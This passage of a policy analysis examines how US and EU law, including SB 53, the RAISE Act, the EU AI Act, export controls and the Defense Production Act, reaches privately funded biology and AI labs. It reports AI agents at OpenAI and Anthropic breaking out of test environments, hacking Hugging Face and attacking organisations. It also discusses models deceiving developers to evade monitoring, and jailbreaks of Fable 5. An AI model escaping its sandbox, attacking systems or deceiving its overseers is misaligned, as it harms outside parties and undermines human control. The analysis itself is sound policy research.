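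FDA agents arrested Zhu in October 2023 on charges of distributing misbranded medical devices and making false statements. The FDA had authority over him because he sold test kits, and it wouldn't have had that basis for acting against a laboratory with the same freezers and no products.

#### What the committee concluded

The committee warned that nobody knew how many similar laboratories existed, because no one was monitoring for them. Citing the GAO, it said the government did not oversee privately funded research on pathogens outside the Select Agent list, even research that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. It called for comprehensive federal regulation.

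The Reedley case is weaker evidence about dangerous research than the contents of its freezers make it seem. The committee thought that the labelled pathogens, apart from Ebola, didn't fit a bioweapons program. It also couldn't establish what Zhu was doing with them, and Han reported in the South China Morning Post that the committee had ended its investigation without being able to answer essential questions. Zhu may have been running little more than a squalid fraud business.

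The case is better evidence of how such laboratories are discovered. Federal officials learned of this one because Harper, a city employee, noticed a hose. The agencies with the most expertise then looked mainly for the things their own rules covered. Zhu was also already breaking several laws. If a careful company had rented a proper building, hired a waste haulier and bought only unlisted pathogens, Harper would have had no reason to investigate.

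### From the 2024 policy to late 2026

Federal rules for experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous also depend on funding. The 2024 U.S. Government policy divided such research into two categories and required federal officials to review work in the second, which might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen, before funding it. Other research got voluntary guidance. Policies before 2025 did not cover research without federal funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

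The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an executive order to revise or replace the policy. It targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work that makes a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat.

In the order, the President told agencies to suspend such work if it had federal money. He also gave his science office 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous experiments done without federal money, and to propose any new laws the strategy needed.

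NIH acted quickly on the research it had authority over. On 18 June it told funded institutions to review all their projects by the end of the month and report any dangerous ones, according to Elliott (2025).

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the new policy for funded research, came out on 20 July, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal research money and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. It can also be sued under the False Claims Act for a false certification.

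The policy has limited reach into privately funded research. Institutions that take federal funds must report each year on any dangerous or borderline experiments paid for from other sources. A laboratory with no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Failing to do so may count against it when it applies for federal grants or contracts, but that would matter only to a laboratory that might apply.

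According to a footnote, the government could not stop all such research in the United States unless Congress acted. The footnote also says a working group will explore what to do about privately funded work. The deadline for the strategy had passed more than eight months earlier.

The American Society for Microbiology, the main professional society for microbiologists in the United States, has objected to the policy even for the laboratories it covers. The society argued that the policy's broad categories would hold back the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Congress would face the same objection if it extended the ban to companies, and scientists made a similar argument successfully in 1977.

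Two other changes in 2026 left the same gap. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy on nearly all biomedical laboratory work involving biohazards. Under the draft, as NIH summarises it, institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website. The rules would apply to all such research at any institution with any NIH funding. NIH asked the public how it might encourage everyone else to comply voluntarily, much as it has encouraged them to do since 1980.

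Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers and could use it to build a pathogen. In November the White House issued a policy that will require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy from certified suppliers, who must check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Private laboratories can still buy from anyone. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would address this, and NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in 2027.

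Nearly fifty years after Congress dropped the recombinant DNA bills, federal officials can order a university to review its experiments within twelve days, but in most cases they can only encourage a private company to do so. This supports the thesis that the sponsor supplied most of the oversight. The main exception is the Select Agent rules, which exist because Congress passed a law.

### Could the government list dangerous AI models?

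The Select Agent rules rely on a list of agents already known to be dangerous, which makes them difficult to apply to a lab such as Safe Superintelligence, though they otherwise look like a good model. Anthrax, for example, had a name and a known effect on people long before any particular laboratory asked to buy it. The supplier knows what it is shipping, and an inspector can test what is in the freezer.

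After training an AI model, a developer may not know what it can do until it has been tested. Suppose Congress made it a crime to keep an unregistered model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. A lab could break this law without realising it, and could avoid finding out by not testing the model. Even a lab that tested in good faith might miss an ability that someone later draws out with better instructions or software.

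The contrast with biology is only partial. Officials in Reedley had the vials but didn't know what they contained, because nobody tested them. Biologists can also create dangers they didn't expect, which no list of known pathogens would include. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals.

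Partly for this reason, the July 2026 policy moved from lists to a judgement about risk. Researchers must consider whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of producing a dangerous result, such as a virus that spreads more easily. If the work may turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and tell their funding agency within 24 hours. Each year, the independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared their work wasn't dangerous.

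A similar rule could work for AI. Developers would predict what a model might be able to do before training it, test it along the way, and stop and notify an official if they found something alarming. But the rule relies heavily on the judgement of people who want to do the research. Biologists making that judgement can at least compare a new virus with its relatives. The U.S. Government policy can also draw on grant applications, which describe an experiment before it starts, but a self-funded lab doesn't submit any.

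The policy hardly applies to AI itself. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new pathogens, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make the designed pathogen. That line makes sense if the danger lies in the pathogen, but an AI model can be dangerous without anyone building anything in a laboratory.

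Legislators could instead set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 operations, above which a legal duty begins. A lab can estimate its computation before training starts, and reaching the threshold takes a large number of chips, which inspectors could check. The threshold is only a rough guide to danger, though. It would cover some large, harmless models and miss a dangerous one that a small lab had trained with a more efficient method, which Sutskever seems to hope to find.

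## Which AI laws reach a lab with no revenue and no released model?

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and all three use a compute threshold. None depends on who paid for the training, so a lab can't avoid them by refusing public money, the way a biology company can avoid the NIH Guidelines.

Most of the duties in these laws don't apply to a lab that sells and releases nothing. The two American laws apply their stricter rules only to companies with large revenues, and most of the EU's rules apply only once a company puts a model on the European market.

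### Who counts as a large developer in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a recent AI chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, ten thousand of them would take almost four months to do that much computing.

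The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. If it trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later improves it with another 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

Frontier developers include anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started a training run intending to pass the threshold. Some duties can therefore begin months before the model is finished.

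A frontier developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company or person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A research lab that belongs to a big technology company can therefore count as large without having sold anything. An independent lab with no sales is not large, and a minority investment from a rich company like Nvidia changes that only if it brings control.

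Money from investors isn't revenue, so a lab such as SSI could raise billions of dollars in a year and stay in the lower tier. Interest on that money might count, because SB 53 doesn't define gross revenue. A lab with $16 billion in the bank at 4% would earn about $640 million a year. But accountants usually record interest separately from revenue, so the lab would have a good argument that it doesn't count.

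California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they used revenue to identify them. This works for most businesses but not for a lab with billions of dollars and no customers. The legislators seem to have expected some trouble with their definitions, because they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether the "large" category still covers "well-resourced" developers. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to make.

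### Internal use and the meaning of "deploy"

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

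The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks. These summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to the monthly cost reports that the A-12 contractors sent to the Navy, since they give an official regular information about work the public can't see.

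The summaries are also much less detailed than those cost reports. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the state gets no underlying test data and has no way to check what a company has written. The summaries can also go out of date quickly. In one of the paper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria.

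Kwon and Casper also criticise the word "extensively". The framework must describe how a company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", but the law doesn't define extensive use. Kwon and Casper overstate the word's importance by treating it as the threshold for the internal-use duties. It appears in only one of the framework's ten required topics, and the duty to send summaries, for example, has no such qualification. The revenue test, which they don't examine, limits these duties far more. A lab with no revenue doesn't have to write a framework or send a summary, however extensively it uses its models.

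Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report, but only when it deploys a model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

Before California passed SB 53, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the EU. It found that "deploy" could, in most cases, mean more than a public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. The broader reading is sensible where a law leaves the word's meaning open, because engineers often talk about deploying a system inside their own company.

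California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, and it defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a lab could hire outside testers without having to publish a report. New York's law has the same definition. Both laws cover internal use in separate clauses that apply only to large developers.

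### What California requires whatever the revenue

Three of SB 53's duties bind a frontier developer that has no revenue and releases nothing.

#### Incident reports

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

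Most of the incidents on the list involve actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it leads to death or injury. So if foreign spies copied a lab's most powerful model, the lab might not have to report it until someone was hurt or killed.

The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lab would have to report such an incident even if it happened entirely inside the lab and involved no injury or customer. But the deadline runs from the day the lab discovers the incident, so a lab with poor monitoring may never have to report anything.

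#### Truthful statements

A frontier developer may not materially mislead anyone about the catastrophic risks of its frontier models or its efforts to control them. The rule exempts mistakes that are honest and reasonable. It isn't limited to public statements, so it could apply to a pitch to investors. But it doesn't require the lab to make any statement, so a lab that publishes nothing has few chances to break it.

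#### Whistleblowers

The protection for employees is more useful. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. It also can't use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the protection doesn't cover a leak to a newspaper.

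Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A small lab may have only a handful, and a lab that gave nobody the job might have none. Other workers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them if they report a breach of SB 53.

The transparency rules concern frontier models, but the whistleblower section covers dangers from any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. Once a lab has become a frontier developer through one large training run, its safety staff can also report dangers from its smaller models.

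SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a lab in the lower tier that hid an incident would break the law without facing them. The Attorney General might try to use California's general law against unlawful business practices, since SB 53 leaves other laws in place, but that route is less certain. A covered employee, however, can sue any frontier developer for retaliation and ask a judge to order it to stop. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

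### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments were partly meant to align the Act with California's law, and both laws now use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

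The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has some differences that matter here:

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a risk framework | Large developers | Large developers |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers | Large developers |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, when they deploy a frontier model | The same |
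| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers, within 15 days | All frontier developers, within 72 hours |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | No such duty |
| Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large developers | No such duty |
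| File a disclosure statement and help pay for the regulator | No such duty | Large developers |
| Pay civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | Large developers | Large developers |

New York's version is stricter with large developers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will administer it. A large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company. That would be useful to know about a secretive lab such as Safe Superintelligence, but a lab without revenue doesn't have to file.

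The law also applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv would have no duties under it unless it did something like rent servers in the state.

Unlike California's office, the new office can write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, and the text doesn't expressly limit these to large developers. The office might therefore ask more of a well-funded lab with no sales, although the lab could object that the legislature deliberately put it in the lower tier.

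### The EU AI Act and internal use

The EU's AI Act has a much lower compute threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. But these duties apply only if the model has a connection to the EU that brings it within the Act.

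Whether EU law applies to a company's own AI usually depends on two legal terms. *Placing on the market* means supplying a model or system in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for its first use in the EU, including the provider's own use. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the software people need to use it.

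The difference matters because the Act's main provision on scope mentions "putting into service" for AI systems but not for models. If a company's staff in Berlin use its own AI system, the Act probably covers the system. It is less clear whether the Act covers the model inside it, and the systemic-risk duties apply to the model.

#### Recital 97

Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, addresses this. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty on its own. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It exempts models used in purely internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

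Lawyers can read that sentence in two ways. It may cancel the exception for the most powerful models, which would then be covered even if they never left the company. Or "relevant" may refer only to the obligations for models the Act already covers, in which case a purely internal model has none. The first reading suits the law's purpose better, because a dangerous model can do harm before its release, but the second is closer to the provision on scope, which is binding. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reviews the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

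Kwon and Casper are more confident that most models in internal use would be covered. Drawing on Pistillo's work, they argue that employees can rarely do much with a model until the company connects it to tools and data, which turns it into a system. But they quote only the part of recital 97 about integration and leave out the exception. A lab with no products would fit that exception unusually well, because its internal work can't be essential to providing a product.

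#### The research exemptions

The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is narrow and would cover, for example, a model built to study safety problems, but not one that helps a company develop its next commercial model. A lab with no commercial model could make a better case for qualifying than OpenAI, though its investors presumably expect it to sell something one day.

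Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption could therefore last indefinitely at a lab that never releases anything, unless internal use counts as putting a system into service, as Kwon and Casper think it does. Even then, somebody would have to decide when an experiment had become a tool the staff relied on, and *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that the boundary between research and commercial work is often blurred.

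*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) reminds researchers in the United States that the EU AI Act can apply to companies outside Europe. Such a company still needs some link to the EU, such as sales there, staff who use the system there, or output used there. A lab that works only in California and Israel and keeps its results to itself has none of these links.

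### The dispute over testing at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two companies broke out of their test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

SB 53 would have required either company to report its break-in only if someone had been injured, the damage had exceeded $1 billion, or the agents had deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

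The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 9 October the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

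The lawyers Constantin cites argue that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. The Commission has at least one good answer. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, pointed out in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. To meet that duty, they must do some of the work before release, when the research exemption would otherwise apply.

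*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also point out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to hack anyone. The strength of the Commission's case may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale in Europe or were research versions that the companies might never have released.

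On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and might open formal proceedings that month or in January.

If EU law does reach such a lab, the European Commission will have stronger tools than either American state. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how companies must give the Commission technical access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts to help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a company with no sales can be fined.

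But even if the Commission won on the research exemption, the law might still not cover a lab like SSI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models in Europe, while SSI has not released one, and the duty to evaluate a model before release presupposes a release.

### A lab with 60 staff and two models

Suppose an independent lab in California has 60 employees, no revenue and no affiliates. It trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another with 5 × 10^25, and uses both only in its own offices. The number of employees makes no difference under any of the three laws.

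**In California**, the larger model makes the lab a frontier developer, starting when it begins the training run with the intention of passing 10^26. The lab then has to:

- report critical safety incidents that involve the larger model;
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from that model;
- tell its covered employees about their rights, and not punish or silence them for reporting a danger from either model;
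- publish a basic transparency report if it ever deploys the larger model.

The lab doesn't have to give the state a framework or summaries of internal-use risk. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require it to report incidents with the smaller model. If the lab had trained only the smaller model, the law wouldn't apply to it.

**In New York**, the lab has no obligations under the Act as long as it keeps its work out of the state. If it ran the larger model on servers in Buffalo after 1 January 2027, it would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and couldn't make misleading statements about the model's catastrophic risks. It wouldn't have to register or send summaries, and the Act's penalties wouldn't apply to it.

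**In the EU**, the lab also has no duties while both models and their output stay in California. That would change if it opened a Paris office whose staff used systems built on the two models. Training them took 5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations, both above the 10^25 threshold, so the Act would presume that both pose systemic risk. The Commission could argue that the lab had to notify it within two weeks and meet all the evaluation, security and reporting duties. The lab would reply that its work was research, or purely internal. It might win, and it could avoid the dispute by closing the office.

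So this lab could train a model using three times the American computation threshold, use it every day, and never have to tell any government that it exists.

### Capable models below the threshold

The example assumes the lab needs a very large training run, but it may not. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He also thought public estimates of the computation behind Claude had typically been too high.

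If Kaplan counts training in the same way as SB 53, most of the Claude models of 2026 are not frontier models under California law, even though Anthropic is a leading AI company. The law would not require Anthropic's framework, transparency reports or internal-use summaries to cover them. The public loses little in this case, because Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway and anyone can pay to try the ones it sells.

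A self-funded lab that matched those models with the same amount of computation would fall outside both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Because it would not be a frontier developer, its safety staff would not have the special whistleblower protection, only the protection of California's general law. SSI could realistically end up in this position unless it uses Nvidia's chips for one very large training run.

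The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a lab would find it harder to stay under, but it would apply only to labs with a connection to Europe.

### How officials would find out

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. Officials need to know how much computation a lab has used, and what it does with its models, before they can tell whether a law applies. But they often can't demand this information until they have established that the law applies. If the lab releases nothing, they have little other evidence.

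Kwon and Casper think New York's disclosure statements partly solve this, because developers have to identify themselves. The requirement does cover large developers, but officials could have found most of those in the business news. A frontier developer with no revenue doesn't have to register in New York or California, and SB 53 gives California's officials no power to ask a lab for its training records. If a lab wrongly decided that it was under the threshold of 10^26 operations, or ignored the law, officials would have no routine way to notice.

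This is why Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential. But in a lab of 60 people, perhaps two or three would count as covered employees under SB 53, and if one of them reported the lab, its managers could probably guess who it was.

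## What can the federal government demand of such a lab under existing powers?

Congress has not passed a law like SB 53, but federal officials can already restrict exports, order companies to answer surveys, subpoena documents and prosecute crimes, even when a lab has no federal contract or grant. In June 2026 they used export controls to take Anthropic's most advanced models offline in one evening.

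### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Only selected customers could use Mythos, while Fable was open to the public and had extra safeguards. Within days of Fable's release, reports emerged that people could override those safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

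Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the company, officials had told it only orally about one possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which other companies' models could also do. This is Anthropic's account, and the government did not publish its own at the time.

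The Commerce Department soon let some American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). On 30 June it ended the controls altogether, as the policy database Digital Policy Alert records. Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

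The order had lasted 18 days. KMS had made a similar bargain in 1970, when it accepted the government's security rules so it could resume its fusion research. In both cases, officials used a power of uncertain legal strength to get promises from a company that wanted to resume work.

### The legal basis and the doubts about it

The Commerce Department's authority most likely came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department normally publishes a list of sensitive goods and technology, and companies need a licence to send the listed items to certain countries. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. Lawfare notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of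 advanced chips to China.

The order could reach people in California because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if a company's engineer only shows a foreign colleague a file.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Lawyers have raised several doubts about it. Officials usually use "is informed" letters to restrict exports to particular buyers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. This letter applied to every foreigner, which Just Security called unprecedented.

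A deeper problem, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, is that someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not a copy of the model. Commerce could argue that some answers contain controlled technology, but its letter named the two models and no particular output. Commerce may have been trying to control answers that the models had not yet produced, but its export office has said that this kind of potential access doesn't count as a release.

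Officials could have avoided this argument if model weights had been on the control list. A Biden administration rule briefly put them there, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

According to Mayer Brown, the first of the letter's two legal grounds was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act. That section lets the department impose interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", including by letter to individual companies. But the government is supposed to identify those technologies first, through a process involving several agencies and a public comment period. A company could ask in court when officials had done this for large language models. Anthropic complied with the order and Commerce withdrew it, so no judge ruled on any of these points.

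Some observers also suspected that the government was unfairly singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Because the order was a private letter to one company, the public had very little basis for judging the officials who sent it. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and on whether other companies' models might face similar restrictions.

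### An unreleased model and an office in Tel Aviv

Commerce would have a stronger legal case against an unreleased model in some ways. Researchers at a lab often handle the model's weights and training code, so the objection about chatbot answers mostly doesn't apply. Export rules also generally exempt published information, but a lab that publishes nothing can't rely on that exemption.

If Commerce sent SSI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, copying the weights to a computer in Tel Aviv would be an ordinary export, and letting Israeli staff work on the model over the internet probably would be too. SSI would have to stop both until Commerce granted a licence. The order would also shut out foreign nationals on the Palo Alto staff. The usual deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents of the United States, but Anthropic mentioned no such exception when it described its order.

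SSI's American employees in Palo Alto could keep working, because an export control doesn't stop a company from training or using a model in the United States. Anthropic had to turn its models off because it had hundreds of millions of users and couldn't check their citizenship. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that the deemed-export rule made compliance impossible, since a company can't keep a foreign-born engineer in its San Francisco office away from its models. That argument is less convincing for a lab of 50 people, whose managers could check everyone's citizenship and restrict access in an afternoon. SSI might lose some of its best researchers, but its model would keep running.

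The order could also give officials more information, because a company that applies for an export licence has to describe the technology and who will receive it. Commerce can attach conditions to the licence, and its rules require exporters to keep records and produce them on request. SSI's office abroad therefore gives the department a way to get information that it wouldn't have with a lab that had one office and an entirely American staff.

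Commerce acted against Fable because Anthropic had announced the model, released it and given people the chance to attack its safeguards. Its letter named both models. Officials could try to write an order covering every model SSI develops, but they would struggle to explain the threat from a model they had never seen.

### The voluntary framework of 2 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models ten days before the letter. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine the cybersecurity risks of new models before releasing them to the public, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

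The order explicitly ruled out treating the framework as authority to require a licence or advance approval. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that this limit applies to developing models as well as releasing them. The Commerce Department could still require an export licence ten days later because it relied on a different law.

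According to Mayer Brown, at least one developer cooperated that month by showing the government what its next models could do and, at the government's request, releasing them first to a small group of partners. Developers planning a launch have good reason to cooperate, especially after what happened to Fable, but a lab with no launch planned has nothing to submit and no release to delay.

Outsiders also struggle to judge the framework itself, because the White House finalised it in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

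### The Defense Production Act

The federal government has come closest to monitoring unreleased models under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure steel, machines and other supplies for the armed forces. Section 705 lets the President demand information from "any person" if it is needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Officials can require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect records and premises, though the Constitution limits their inspections. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

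In October 2023 President Biden used this power in an executive order on AI. It applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them;
- who held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do something dangerous.

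Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, which takes 20,000 chips that can each reach 5 × 10^15.

The Biden order required companies to report on training whether or not they planned a release, and it had no revenue test. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes it more narrowly, as a duty to test models and share the results before public deployment. A lab like SSI would have had to report if it planned a large enough training run, and officials could have compared its answers with its reported computing power. In this respect the order suited a secretive lab much better than SB 53 does.

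By January 2024 Commerce was using the Act to collect information from developers. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. Technology groups threatened to challenge the order in court, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to NOTUS.

The groups had a reasonable argument. Congress wrote the Act to help the government get supplies, and a lab that sells nothing isn't a supplier. Officials could reply that they can't know whether American industry could support national defence without asking about its most powerful AI. That reply justifies a survey of computing clusters and security well, but regular reports on safety tests less well. The Act's rules on information also require officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they start, and to make sure that adequate data isn't already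 available elsewhere.

Trump's repeal ended the reporting duty but did not change the statute. A president could impose a similar duty again without a new AI law, provided Congress had kept the Act in force. A 2018 law extended most of the Act, including section 705, only to 30 September 2025, so a new reporting order would depend on later extensions. Section 705 gives the President these powers for two years after the Act lapses. Officials could therefore argue for using them during that period, but a lab might answer that section 705 had expired with the rest of the Act.

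### The SI Force and its December deadline

Six companies have promised to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported this as a deadline that the White House's SI Force had set for frontier developers, but it is not a rule for the whole industry.

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to bring in outside auditors, and to have a board committee review the results. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*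 (Duball) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) on social media on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members named that day were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

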